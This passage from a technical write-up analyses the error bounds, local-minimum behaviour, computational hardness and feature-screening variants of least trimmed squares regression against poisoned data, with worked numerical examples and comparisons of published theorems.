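of the total sum of squares, where φ is the normal density. The displaced rows can hold at most this fraction of the squared noise, hence at most hTσ². Removing m rows likewise takes away at most this fraction of the curvature in any direction, so κ = 1 − T. Over the whole clean set the noise-feature products nearly cancel, so their sum over G is about the negative of their sum over D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of that sum to $hT\sigma\|\Delta\|_2$. With t for $\|\Delta\|_2$,

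$$(1-T)\,t^2\le 2T\sigma t+T\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\le\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{1-\sqrt T}.$$

At ε = 1%, α is 0.0101, z is 2.572 and φ(z) is 0.0146, so T = 0.0101 + 0.0751 = 0.0852. The square root of T is 0.292, and the limit is 0.292/0.708 = 0.41σ. One per cent of the rows can account for 8.5% of the squared noise because the attacker's rows displace the noisiest ones.

This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since it allows the displaced rows to have the largest noise and the most informative features at the same time. A small rearrangement avoids the problem. Adding the squared residuals of the rows in D to both sides of the inequality for G gives

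$$\sum_{i\in C}(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;2\sum_{i\in C}e_i\,x_i^\top\Delta+\sum_{i\in D}r_i(\hat\beta)^2 .$$

For any fixed Δ the clean residuals are normal with variance σ² + t², and with n far above p the largest m of their squares add up to at most about hT(σ² + t²), whatever Δ the fit ends up with. The products over C cancel as before, so t² ≤ T(σ² + t²) and

$$t\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{1-T}} .$$

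At ε = 1% this limit is 0.31σ. No smaller limit holds for this estimator in large samples. Berrendero and Zamar's formula for the worst-case bias of LTS reduces to the same expression as the planted share approaches the trimmed share, so attacks can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

An attacker under ε-corruption can also choose which m clean rows to replace. The fit may then omit up to 2m rows of the original sample, m that the attacker overwrote and m that the planted rows displaced. The same rearrangement works on the original sample, with α = 2ε in the formula for T.

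| Poisoned share | T | Limit with Cauchy–Schwarz | Sharper limit | Sharper limit if the attacker picks the rows to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0127 | 0.13σ | 0.11σ | 0.15σ |
| 1% | 0.0852 | 0.41σ | 0.31σ | 0.41σ |
| 10% | 0.468 | 2.2σ | 0.94σ | 1.4σ |

All of these values leave out sampling error. A bound for an actual n has to hold for every possible set of displaced rows at once, and the simplest way to ensure this is again a union bound. For plain LTS with n = 10,000, 20 features and no intercept, standard inequalities for Gaussian matrices, applied to the sharper argument, limit the error to 0.34σ for ten planted rows and 0.75σ for a hundred, with probability at least 95%. For a thousand planted rows they give no limit, although the large-sample value is 0.94σ. The union bound is loose here for the same reason as in Zuo's theorem. Least squares on the clean rows alone would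 typically have an error of about 0.045σ.

### Many features and the rate

When p is comparable with n or larger, the constraint on the coefficients keeps the argument alive. Let S be the set of the s features with non-zero true coefficients. If the fitted coefficients outside S add up to some absolute total, those inside S must have shrunk by at least as much for the whole to stay within $\|\beta^*\|_1$. In symbols,

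$$\|\Delta_{S^c}\|_1\le\|\Delta_S\|_1,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad\|\Delta\|_1\le2\sqrt s\,\|\Delta\|_2 .$$

The error is therefore concentrated on few coefficients, so the curvature needs to remain after removal only in such directions. This is possible even when p exceeds n. For a single feature, the average noise-feature product over the clean rows is of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the largest of p such averages is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log p/n}$. Multiplying this maximum by $\|\Delta\|_1$ adds a sampling term of order $\sigma\sqrt{s\log p/n}$.

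For the attacker's term, z² grows like 2 log(1/ε) as ε becomes small, so T is of order ε log(1/ε). For Gaussian features the complete result has the form

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{n}},$$

where the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. It requires ε below some constant and n above a constant multiple of s log p, so that κ stays away from zero in the relevant directions.

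Only the sampling term shrinks as clean data accumulate. With 2,000 features, ten non-zero coefficients and 1% poisoning, the sampling term and the attacker's term are equal at about 1,650 rows if we ignore constants. With more rows, the attacker's term is larger. The worst planted rows do cause an error of that size at any n, so the attacker's term is not just a product of the proof, unlike the leftover error in Zuo's bound for clean data.

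The rate alone is a poor guide to the numerical size of the Cauchy–Schwarz limit. The expression $\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ is 0.083 at 0.1% poisoning, 0.21 at 1% and 0.48 at 10%. The limit is 1.5 times as large at 0.1% and 4.5 times as large at 10%. This ratio grows because the lost curvature in the denominator has a larger effect as poisoning increases.

An analyst doesn't know $\|\beta^*\|_1$. A constraint set too low excludes $\beta^*$, so the opening comparison fails, while one set too high allows extra error outside $S$, which weakens the sampling term.

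### Why leverage points do no extra harm

The features of the planted rows do not appear in the final inequality, so a planted row can lie however far from the rest of the data without changing the bound. Planted rows entered the argument only through the kept loss, where their squared residuals were dropped because they are at least zero. The noise and the curvature both come from clean rows.

In the six-row example, the five clean rows have squared errors that add up to 0.04 at the line y = 2x. Whatever sixth row the attacker plants, the exact fit with h = 5 must keep at least four clean rows, and their squared residuals must add up to at most 0.04. Checking the possible sets of clean rows shows that the slope must lie between about 1.91 and 2.06. The ordinary least squares slope on the same data has no such limits.

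Leverage still helps the attacker reach the limit. In Berrendero and Zamar's worst case, the planted rows lie arbitrarily far out, and the correct fit has unbounded error on them. Even so, with 10% poisoning and 10% trimming, the damage is at most 0.94σ for Gaussian data.

The features of the clean rows matter much more. If a few clean rows carry most of the information about a coefficient, planted rows that displace them can remove that information. When a single feature follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, planted rows that make up 1% of the data can displace clean rows holding 36% of its curvature, compared with 8.5% for a Gaussian feature. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit rises from 0.41σ to 0.73σ. Berrendero and Zamar found the same tendency in the exact worst-case bias of three other robust estimators. The bias was largest for features with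 three degrees of freedom and close to its Gaussian value for those with twelve.

Skewed binary features are another problem. Hubert and colleagues warn that standard robust methods may ignore a feature that is zero in 90% of rows. In the derivation, a feature that is non-zero in m or fewer clean rows has no curvature left after removal, so the bound does not limit the error in its coefficient. This is a serious gap for rare words and phrases.

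Even so, the condition is much milder than the incoherence that Zuo's estimation theorem requires. With an intercept and the earlier feature, which equals +1 in 500 rows and −1 in the other 500, dropping 100 of the +1 rows violates incoherence, but removing any 100 rows reduces the curvature in every direction by at most 20%. An analyst can't verify the condition directly for a large dataset, because nothing marks which rows are clean and there are too many possible removals to check one by one. The bound therefore depends on assumed properties of the data and doesn't provide a certificate that the analyst can compute.

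### Published results of the same form

In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) call clean data resilient if its large subsets agree with the whole. They introduced resilience as a criterion under which an analyst can recover a property such as the mean despite a large fraction of arbitrary extra data. If every large subset has nearly the same average as the full clean set, the few rows outside any such subset cannot hold much of the total.

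*Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* (2023) sets out a version for regression. It considers every subset that contains at least a 1 − α share of the clean rows and limits the following:

- the average product of noise and features, in every direction
- the difference between the subset's curvature and that of the feature distribution
- the difference between the subset's mean squared noise and σ²

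These are the same quantities that decide the error in the derivation above. (The definition also limits the average of the features themselves.)

*Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (You and Liu, January 2026) contains a theorem for the exact trimmed fit. The adversary sees the clean sample and can replace any εn rows, including their features. The estimator minimises the average of a middle range of the ordered losses, and LTS is the special case that trims only the largest. The theorem covers linear regression and some nonlinear models, and it doesn't require screening the features for outliers first. Such screening brought only limited benefits in the paper's experiments.

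Their assumptions are weaker than Gaussian data. The features need a finite fourth moment, and the noise needs a finite moment of some order k above 2. For linear regression with uncorrelated features of unit variance, the error is at most of order

$$\sigma\sqrt p\,\sqrt{\frac pn+\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n}\;+\;\sigma_k\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}n\Big)^{1/2-1/k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the k-th root of the k-th absolute moment of the noise. The exponent in the second term reflects how much squared noise the displaced rows can hold. With k = 4 the attacker's part grows like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, which is 0.32 at 1% poisoning, compared with 0.1 for $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For Gaussian noise every moment is finite, and taking k near 2 log(1/ε) turns $\sigma_k\varepsilon^{1/2-1/k}$ into the order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ again.

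The weaker assumptions make the guarantee much weaker in high dimensions. The term containing the poisoned share has a factor of $\sqrt p$ that is absent from the Gaussian calculation. The theorem also applies only when ε is below an unspecified constant divided by the mean of $\|x\|^4$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the feature vector. For 100 standard Gaussian features, that mean is 10,200. If the constant were 1, the theorem would cover poisoning of at most about 0.01% of rows. If the matching constant in its sample-size condition were also 1, the theorem would require just over a million rows.

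Other papers prove similar bounds in different ways. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) proves an LTS bound for data whose features have first passed through an outlier filter. *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis* (2016) gives a rate for sparse LTS with nearly the same two terms, and its result also covers local minima that an algorithm might return instead of the exact solution. Exact solutions remain hard to find, although *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a branch-and-bound search for them.

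Other methods can improve on the square-root dependence on ε. When only the responses are corrupted, *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves an error of order σε log(1/ε) for a procedure that alternates between trimming and refitting. With planted features, the error of exact LTS cannot be bounded by a constant multiple of ε. Berrendero and Zamar showed that, for LTS and a broad class of other estimators that depend on the data through their residuals, the worst-case bias divided by ε goes to infinity as ε goes to zero.

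### When the analyst misjudges ε

The derivation assumed that the analyst trims exactly as many rows as the attacker planted. If the attacker plants one more row than the analyst trims, every set of h rows contains a planted one, as in the breakdown proof. The kept loss at β\* then includes a residual that the attacker can make arbitrarily large, so the opening comparison no longer bounds the loss of the fit.

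With 10% trimming and Gaussian data, the worst-case error jumps from 0.94σ when the planted share is just below 10% to unbounded when it is just above. The analyst cannot detect this failure from the output, because planted rows on a rival surface have small residuals under the poisoned fit.

You and Liu's theorem also requires the trimmed share to exceed ε by at least a constant multiple of ε + log(1/δ)/n. Their proof relies on this margin so that the fit can trim the extreme clean rows that heavy-tailed noise produces, as well as the planted rows.

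Trimming too many rows does less damage. Let τ be the trimmed share, with τ at least ε. The planted rows can now help to push out up to τn clean rows, which increases the possible loss of curvature. But the comparison at β\* also benefits, because β\* can discard the clean rows with the largest noise. Write T(a) for the value of T when a share a of the clean rows is missing. Including both effects in the sharper argument gives

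$$t^2\le\sigma^2\,\frac{T(a)-T(b)}{1-T(a)},\qquad a=\frac{\tau}{1-\varepsilon},\quad b=\frac{\tau-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This again agrees with Berrendero and Zamar's formula for LTS. The table gives its values for Gaussian data, along with the estimator's efficiency on clean data, which equals 1 − T(τ). An efficiency of 56% means that LTS needs 100 rows to match the accuracy of least squares with 56.

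| Trimmed share | Worst-case error, 1% poisoned | Worst-case error, 10% poisoned | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31σ | no limit | 92% |
| 10% | 0.22σ | 0.94σ | 56% |
| 25% | 0.22σ | 0.83σ | 28% |
| 50% | 0.26σ | 1.0σ | 7% |

Moderate over-trimming lowers the worst-case error for Gaussian data, but it increases sampling error and makes the design condition stricter. At 25% trimming, the analyst needs about 3.6 times as many rows as with least squares to get the same accuracy on clean data. The data must also retain enough curvature after any quarter of the rows is removed, so the guarantee doesn't cover features that are active in fewer than a quarter of the rows.

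Hubert and colleagues recommend a second step that recovers much of the lost efficiency. It uses the LTS residuals to estimate σ, discards rows with residuals above about 2.24 times that estimate, and fits ordinary least squares to the rest. The refitted coefficients have the same breakdown point as LTS, but they no longer minimise the trimmed loss, so the error limits in the table do not apply to them.

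An analyst who has a credible upper limit on ε should therefore trim at least that much. Under some models, the number of bad rows can be estimated from the data. Berenguer Rico, Johansen and Nielsen, in *A model where the least trimmed squares estimator is maximum likelihood*, discuss consistent estimation of h when the outliers lie outside the range of the good observations, but an attacker has no reason to put them there. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* studies a version that needs no preset number of trimmed rows and instead adds a fixed penalty μ to the objective for each row it drops. The analyst must choose μ, which sets how large a squared residual must be for the row to be dropped. A sensible value depends on σ, so the analyst has to guess the noise level instead of ε.

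## Yang, Lozano and Aravkin's bound for solutions an algorithm can reach

The error limits for exact LTS assume that the analyst has found the best set of rows to keep. Even with only 100 rows and five to trim, there are about 75 million possible sets. Standard software runs a local search instead, and its output can be far from the exact fit.

### Fit, trim, refit

The usual search keeps the h rows with the smallest squared residuals under the current fit, then refits to those rows by least squares, or by the lasso for sparse LTS. It repeats these two steps until the set of kept rows no longer changes. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen's Fast-LTS program works this way, as does TRIM, a defence against poisoned regression data.

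The search always stops. Refitting cannot raise the sum of squared residuals on the kept rows, because least squares minimises that sum, and switching to the rows with the h smallest residuals cannot raise it either. Since there are only finitely many sets of h rows, the sum must eventually stop falling. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* calls the end point a local minimum, which here means that neither step alone can improve the fit. A different set of rows may still have a much lower loss.

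Suppose 95 clean rows lie exactly on y = x, with x evenly spaced from −1 to 1. An attacker plants five rows at (10, −10), and the analyst fits a line through the origin and trims five rows. Least squares on all 100 rows gives a slope of −0.88. At that slope, the planted rows have absolute residuals of about 1.2, while clean rows near x = ±1 have almost 1.9. The search therefore drops five clean rows and refits, which moves the slope to −0.90. The same five clean rows still have the largest residuals, so the search stops with every planted row in the fit.

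The trimmed sum of squares is 104 at this local minimum and zero at a slope of 1, which is the slope exact LTS returns. Since the clean rows have no noise, the error limit for the exact fit is also zero.

The search ends at −0.90 only if the starting slope is between about −1.22 and −0.82, and from any other start it finds the slope of 1. Fast-LTS exploits this by starting from many small random subsets. Here one row is enough to fix a line through the origin, and 94 of the 100 rows give the correct slope. But with p features a subset needs p rows to fix the coefficients, and the probability that all of them are clean is only about (1 − ε)^p. For 20 features and 10% poisoning that is 12%, so a few dozen starts are enough. For 2,000 features and 1% poisoning it is about two in a billion. A sparsity penalty permits smaller starting subsets, though a handful of rows contains little information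 about 2,000 coefficients.

An attacker can also make the trapped fit's error arbitrarily large. If the five planted rows are at (10, −1000), the search that starts from all rows settles at a slope of about −95. Exact LTS still returns a slope of 1 because five planted rows are below its breakdown point, but that breakdown guarantee doesn't extend to the search algorithm.

### An error bound at every local minimum

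In *A General Family of Trimmed Estimators for Robust High-dimensional Data Analysis*, Yang, Lozano and Aravkin (2018) bounded the error at any point where such a search can stop. They write sparse LTS with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each row:

$$\min_{\beta,\,w}\;\frac1{2h}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1,\qquad \sum_i w_i=h,\quad \|\beta\|_1\le\rho .$$

For fixed coefficients, the best weights are 1 for the h smallest residuals and 0 for the rest, so weighting the rows this way is equivalent to trimming. Their algorithm saves computation by reselecting the rows after each small gradient step instead of after a complete refit. They proved that for a convex loss, the selection stops changing after finitely many steps if no two selections have the same optimal value. After that, the algorithm solves an ordinary lasso problem on a fixed set of rows.

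Let $\tilde\beta$ and $\tilde w$ be the coefficients and weights at a local minimum, and let $\Delta=\tilde\beta-\beta^*$. Let C be the clean rows and B the m planted ones. For a planted row, write $\delta_i=y_i-x_i^\top\beta^*$ for the distance of its response from the true regression value. A small step from $\tilde\beta$ towards $\beta^*$ cannot lower the objective while the weights stay fixed, and this gives

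$$\frac1h\sum_{i\in C}\tilde w_i(x_i^\top\Delta)^2+\frac1h\sum_{i\in B}\tilde w_i(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\;\le\;\frac1h\sum_{i\in C}\tilde w_i e_i\,x_i^\top\Delta+\frac1h\sum_{i\in B}\tilde w_i\delta_i\,x_i^\top\Delta+\lambda\big(\|\beta^*\|_1-\|\tilde\beta\|_1\big).$$

The argument for exact LTS compared the loss of the fit with the loss at β\*. That doesn't work here because a local minimum may have a higher loss than β\*. The new inequality compares slopes of the objective instead, so its right-hand side includes a term that multiplies the planted rows' response corruption by their features.

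Theorem 1 needs two conditions. The first is restricted strong convexity, a form of the curvature requirement that the exact fit also needed. The kept clean rows must satisfy

$$\frac1h\sum_{i\in C}\tilde w_i(x_i^\top\Delta)^2\ge\kappa\|\Delta\|_2^2-\tau_1\|\Delta\|_1^2 .$$

The second limits how hard the planted rows can pull the fit away from β\*:

$$\frac1h\sum_{i\in B}\tilde w_i\,(x_i^\top\Delta-\delta_i)\,x_i^\top\Delta\ge-\tau_2\|\Delta\|_2-\tau_3\|\Delta\|_1 .$$

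The penalty λ must be at least four times the largest average noise-feature product on the kept clean rows, and at least four times 2ρτ₁ + τ₃. The theorem then states that

$$\|\tilde\beta-\beta^*\|_2\le\frac1\kappa\Big(\tfrac32\lambda\sqrt s+\tau_2\Big).$$

The theorem involves no probability at this stage, so we can check it on the trapped fit. With one feature and no noise, λ, τ₁ and τ₃ can all be zero. The kept clean rows give κ = 0.29. Each of the five planted rows has δ = −20 and x = 10, so τ₂ = 5 × 20 × 10/95 = 10.5, and the limit is 10.5/0.29, or about 36. The theorem holds for the trapped fit, but its limit is 19 times the actual error of 1.9. Nearly all of the gap comes from one step in the proof, which drops the planted rows' squared terms from the left side of the inequality. If we keep them, the limit equals the actual error.

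### The rate for sparse regression

Corollary 1 turns the theorem into a rate for random data. It assumes that all feature vectors, including those of the planted rows, are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, so it covers only response-only corruption. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, the clean rows must outnumber the planted ones, and the analyst must keep no more rows than are clean. With λ proportional to $\sqrt{\log p/h}$, the error at a local minimum is then at most

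$$c'\left(\sqrt{\frac{s\log p}{h}}+c''\sqrt{\frac{m\log p}{h}}\right)$$

with high probability. The 2017 preprint has the factor c″ and says that it is below 1. The journal version leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

At 1% poisoning, m/h is 0.0101, and for p = 2,000, log p is 7.6, so the second square root is 0.28 at any sample size. The two square roots are equal when the number of planted rows equals the number of non-zero coefficients. With ten non-zero coefficients, this happens at 1,000 rows, and beyond that the poisoning term is larger. If the number of planted rows stays fixed while clean data accumulate, both terms shrink.

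A value of 0.28 looks close to the 0.31σ that limits exact LTS in large samples with Gaussian data. But c′ multiplies it, and c′ depends on the attack. The paper's appendix gives

$$\tau_2=4\sqrt{\|\Sigma\|}\;\max_{i\in B}|\delta_i|\;\sqrt{\log p}\;\frac mh,$$

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The rate appears only after the proof assumes that $m\max_i\delta_i^2/h$ stays below a constant. Yang and colleagues explain in a footnote that the planted rows' squared errors should not exceed those of the good rows. Taking σ² as the constant permits planted responses up to about 10σ from the true values at 1% poisoning.

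For uncorrelated features with unit variance, τ₂ is then 1.1σ. The appendix also bounds κ from below by

$$\kappa_1\frac{(2h-n)^2}{4h^2},$$

where κ₁ is an unspecified constant that can be at most about 1 for such features. Even at κ₁ = 1 the curvature bound is only 0.245, and the poisoning part of the error limit becomes 4.5σ. This is about fifteen times the limit for exact LTS, against an attacker who cannot touch the features. Part of the loss is avoidable: the proof allows fractional weights, whereas the algorithm keeps or drops whole rows. With whole rows the curvature is at least about 0.91 in large samples, which brings the limit down to 1.2σ.

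Rescaling the model does not help with the bound on δ, although the 2017 preprint called the bound harmless because one can always rescale. Dividing all features and responses by 10 makes δ ten times smaller, but it makes both τ₂ and κ a hundred times smaller, so the error limit does not change. The journal version replaced the remark with a concession that an adversarial corruption can create a local minimum at the wrong estimate.

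Corollary 2 also allows planted features. It replaces the Gaussian assumption on the planted rows with a number f such that the spectral norm of their feature matrix (the most it can stretch any unit vector) is at most $f\sqrt{m\log p}$. The stated rate stays the same, with f included in the constant. For 100 independent standard Gaussian rows with 2,000 features, f is about 2. If the attacker instead plants 100 copies of one such row, f is about 16, although no single row looks unusual. f grows without limit as the planted feature values get larger.

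With planted features, some dependence on the attack is unavoidable. The fit at a slope of −95 is a local minimum, so any bound that covers all local minima must grow with the corruption. With response-only corruption and n far above p, the dependence on δ seems to be mostly a weakness of the proof. A planted response 100σ from its true value raises the 4.5σ figure to 45σ, yet a search that starts from least squares would drop that row at once.

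The proof does not account for this because it never uses the trimming. At a local minimum, the kept rows are those with the smallest residuals, but the proof only requires the coefficients to be a penalised fit to whichever rows have nonzero weight. The same bound would hold for a lasso fitted to h rows picked at random, so it cannot show that trimming reduces the harm from poisoning.

The proof would even work better if the algorithm picked rows at random. To establish the first condition, the appendix treats the kept clean rows as an i.i.d. sample and bounds their noise-feature products as if the weights had been fixed in advance. Neither step is valid as written, because the algorithm chooses rows by their residuals. Zuo uses a union bound over all subsets to deal with this problem. Bounding the contribution of the dropped clean rows separately, as in the analysis of exact LTS, would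 probably repair the proof without changing the rate, but the constants would grow.

The paper's experiments support trimming more strongly than its theorem does. In simulated regressions with ten responses and 300 features, Yang, Lozano and Aravkin shifted the noise of some rows by a random amount averaging 2, against a clean noise variance of 0.01. Trimming lowered the average estimation error by 6% with 5% contamination, and by 23% to 26% with contamination between 10% and 30%. Because the shifts were random, the simulations do not test trimming against an attacker who aims for a bad local minimum.

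### How hard the exact fit is to find

Solving LTS exactly would avoid bad local minima, but Bernholt's *Robust Estimators are Hard to Compute* (2006) proves that LTS and several related estimators are NP-hard to compute. An algorithm that solved every instance of LTS in polynomial time would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The paper also constructs a dataset on which ltsReg, the LTS routine in the statistics software R, has a probability below 0.0001 of finding the correct answer.

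The difficulty comes mainly from the number of features. *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact algorithm that takes on the order of n² steps for a line in the plane and $n^{p+2}$ steps for p features and an intercept, with p at least 2. Approximation is not much easier. If the analyst trims a fixed share of the rows and accepts any fit whose loss is within a constant factor of the minimum, the paper's lower bound on the number of steps is of order $n^p$. This bound depends on an unproved assumption about how long it takes to detect whether p + 2 of n points lie on a common hyperplane.

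Relaxing the loss and the number of kept rows together makes the problem easier. Mount and colleagues solve LTS exactly on a random sample, and for a fixed number of features their running time grows only in proportion to n. Even so, at a tolerance of 0.1 with 20 features, their running-time formula includes a term of 10⁴⁴ steps.

*Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (Meng, Gómez and Mazumder, 2026) presents the most capable exact solver to date. The solver uses branch and bound, which divides the possible solutions into groups and calculates a lower bound on the loss within each group. If that bound exceeds the loss of the best fit found so far, the solver can discard the group without examining its members.

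Yang, Lozano and Aravkin use a fixed penalty μ for each dropped row, so an optimal fit keeps the rows whose absolute residuals are below √(2μ) and drops those above. Deciding whether to keep a row therefore confines the coefficients to a band or to one side of it. Decisions about several rows often contradict each other, and the solver can then rule out every solution that combines them. If it solves each subproblem exactly, it needs to examine at most on the order of $n^{p+1}$ groups of solutions. In practice it needs far fewer. For one dataset with 86 rows and seven features, the limit is about a billion, but the commercial solver Gurobi finished after 15,000.

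Earlier exact methods could handle roughly 100 rows and ten features. The table shows how many seconds, on average, the new solver took to prove that its fit to synthetic data was within 1% of optimal.

| Rows | 10 features | 20 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 53.4 |
| 5,000 | 35.7 | 49.2 | 750.6 |

These datasets are easy. Each has ten outliers, only 0.2% of 5,000 rows, with large random errors in their responses. The true regression values vary 50 times as much as the noise. With 2,000 rows and 20 features, lowering that ratio from 50 to 20 left nine of ten instances unsolved after an hour. Performance also deteriorated when there were more than 15 outliers or when the errors in their responses were smaller, and an attacker can choose both the number of outliers and the size of their errors.

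The solver also depends on a ridge penalty, which adds the squared coefficients to the objective and pulls them towards zero. The average unproved gap after an hour was 32% at a twentieth of the default penalty. On real data, the researchers set the penalty to twenty times the default, enough to shrink coefficients by about a sixth when features are uncorrelated and on the same scale. The solver finished each of the seven smaller datasets within about two minutes, but it finished none of the six larger ones (323 to 3,848 rows) within an hour. Gurobi finished two of those six with the same formulation.

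Meng and colleagues compared their solutions with those of the alternating search on all 13 real datasets. The search ended with a strictly worse objective in more than half of the cases. The gap exceeded 1% in more than a tenth of them and reached about 30%.

No comparable solver exists for sparse LTS with thousands of features. The 2026 method is designed for data with many more rows than features, and at p = 2,000 a limit of order $n^{p+1}$ is too large to be useful in practice.

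### What a proved gap adds

Branch and bound is useful even when it doesn't finish, because it reports a lower bound L on the optimal loss alongside the loss U of its best fit. The relative gap is g = (U − L)/U. The error limit for exact LTS rested on the fact that the fit's kept loss cannot exceed the squared noise of the clean rows. With a proved gap, it cannot exceed that amount divided by 1 − g. Carrying the extra loss through the sharper argument for Gaussian data gives

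$$\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|_2\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{T+g/(1-g)}{1-T}},$$

where T is again the largest share of the squared noise that the displaced clean rows can hold. The values below are for large samples in which the analyst trims exactly as many rows as the attacker planted.

| Proved gap | Error limit, 1% poisoned | Error limit, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31σ | 0.94σ |
| 1% | 0.32σ | 0.95σ |
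| 10% | 0.46σ | 1.0σ |
| 50% | 1.1σ | 1.7σ |

A gap of 1% barely weakens the guarantee, and even with a gap of 50% the error limit does not depend on where the planted rows lie. This is much stronger than a bound for all local minima. The alternating search gives no lower bound on the optimal loss, so an analyst who gets the slope of −0.90 has no warning that the fit is poor. A solver would report a gap of 100% for that fit, since the optimal loss is zero.

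The conversion is less direct for the 2026 solver because its objective also includes the ridge penalty and the penalty for dropped rows. The conditions on the data must still hold even when a solver has proved a gap. For example, if the attacker plants six rows and the analyst trims five, a solver can prove that a badly poisoned fit is optimal.

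## Trimmed regression after screening the inputs

The search was trapped at a slope of −0.90 because the planted rows were at x = 10. Those five rows out of 100 accounted for 94% of the sum of squared feature values, so the first least-squares line followed them and the search treated clean rows as outliers. An attacker who could change only responses would have no such rows to corrupt. The first guarantees for the alternating search therefore assumed clean features, and later researchers screened the features before trimming.

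### When only the responses are corrupted

Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) analysed the search in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*. They called it TORRENT and started it from a least-squares fit to all rows. In their model, the attacker sees the features, the true coefficients and the noise before choosing which m responses to change and by how much.

The guarantee depends on two numbers that describe the features. Let Λ be the largest value of $\sum_{i\in S}(x_i^\top u)^2$ over all sets S of m rows and all directions u of length one, and let λ be the smallest value over all sets of h rows. The theorem requires

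$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\frac{\Lambda}{\lambda}<1,$$

so no m rows may carry much of the information about any direction.

Suppose first that the clean responses contain no noise, and let $b_i$ be the amount by which the attacker shifts response $i$. After a refit, only the corrupted rows still in the fit contribute to the error $\Delta$, whose length is at most $\sqrt\Lambda/\lambda$ times that of the vector of their shifts. The residual on a clean row is $-x_i^\top\Delta$. The next selection keeps corrupted rows only if their residuals are no larger than those of the clean rows they displace, so when $\Delta$ is small, the shifts that remain must be small too. Each round multiplies the length of the vector of remaining shifts by at most $(1+\sqrt2)\Lambda/\lambda$. If this factor is below 1, the error shrinks geometrically to zero however large the original shifts were. In the trapped example the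 factor is about 37, so the guarantee does not apply.

For Gaussian features, Bhatia and colleagues state that the condition holds with high probability if the trimmed share is below 1/65 and n is at least a constant multiple of p. Their written proof reaches only 1/190, but they say that tighter inequalities would give 1/65. Both figures are pessimistic for large samples. Let T(a) again be the largest share of a sum of squared Gaussian values that a fraction a of the rows can hold. When n is far above p, Λ is nT(m/n) and λ is n(1 − T(m/n)), so the condition holds up to a trimmed share of 5.4%. No method can withstand an attacker who controls half the responses, because that attacker can generate them from a rival coefficient vector. TORRENT did well in simulations with about 40% of the responses corrupted, but the corrupted rows and their shifts were chosen at random.

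Noise weakens the guarantee considerably. The condition becomes $\eta=4\sqrt{\Lambda/\lambda}<1$, which Gaussian features satisfy only up to a trimmed share of about 0.6%, and the remaining error is of order σ. Following the constants through the proof gives a large-sample limit of

$$\frac{2(1+\sqrt2)\,\sigma}{(1-\eta)\sqrt{1-T}}.$$

The last step of the published proof omits the factor 1 − η. The limit is 8.9σ at 0.1% corruption and falls only to 4.8σ as the corruption goes to zero. The proof treats the noise as an arbitrary vector of a given length. Such a vector could equal $x_i^\top u$ on every row, which no method could distinguish from a change in β\*. The proof therefore cannot make use of the cancellation of independent noise.

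Two years later, *Consistent Robust Regression* (Bhatia, Kamalaruban and colleagues) removed the leftover error by assuming a weaker attacker, who chooses the shifts without seeing the features, coefficients or noise. Its method, CRR, keeps every row and estimates the shifts. It subtracts the current estimates from the responses, fits least squares to all rows, and sets the new estimates to the k largest residuals of the original responses. Once the estimates stop changing, the adjusted rows have zero residual and the fit is the least squares fit to the other rows, so CRR stops at the same kind of point as the trimming search.

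The error of CRR is at most of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac pn\log\frac{np}{\delta}},$$

which goes to zero as rows accumulate. But the theorem allows at most one corrupted response in 20,000, or 50 in a million. The researchers call this constant improvable and found CRR robust to much more corruption in experiments. They doubt that any method could be consistent against an attacker who sees the data, since that attacker can bias the noise.

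*Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that tolerates a much larger corrupted share. The method adapts the cutoff as it runs and uses randomness to escape bad stopping points. It is consistent even when the corrupted share of responses approaches one. Such a result can hold only against weaker attackers, because the limit is one half when attackers see the data.

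### Filtering the features

Pensia and colleagues allow ε-corruption, which includes planted features. To handle these, they filter the data using the features alone and then apply the CRR iteration to the remaining rows.

The filter requires the covariance of the clean features to be known. It finds the direction in which the remaining rows have the largest variance. If that variance is well above its expected value, the filter discards rows at random, with rows far out in that direction more likely to be discarded, and then repeats the check. In the trapped example, the clean features have a mean square of about 1/3, while the full dataset has 5.3. If the filter removes one row at a time with probability proportional to x², the first row removed is a planted one with probability 94%. On average, the filter removes fewer than one clean row before all five planted rows are gone.

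Planted rows with ordinary-looking features can pass the filter, but the filter limits their combined effect. With high probability, every large subset of the remaining rows has a mean close to zero and a covariance close to the expected one, so no small subset carries much information about any direction. Bhatia and colleagues had to assume this last condition, whereas the filter ensures it, even with heavy-tailed features.

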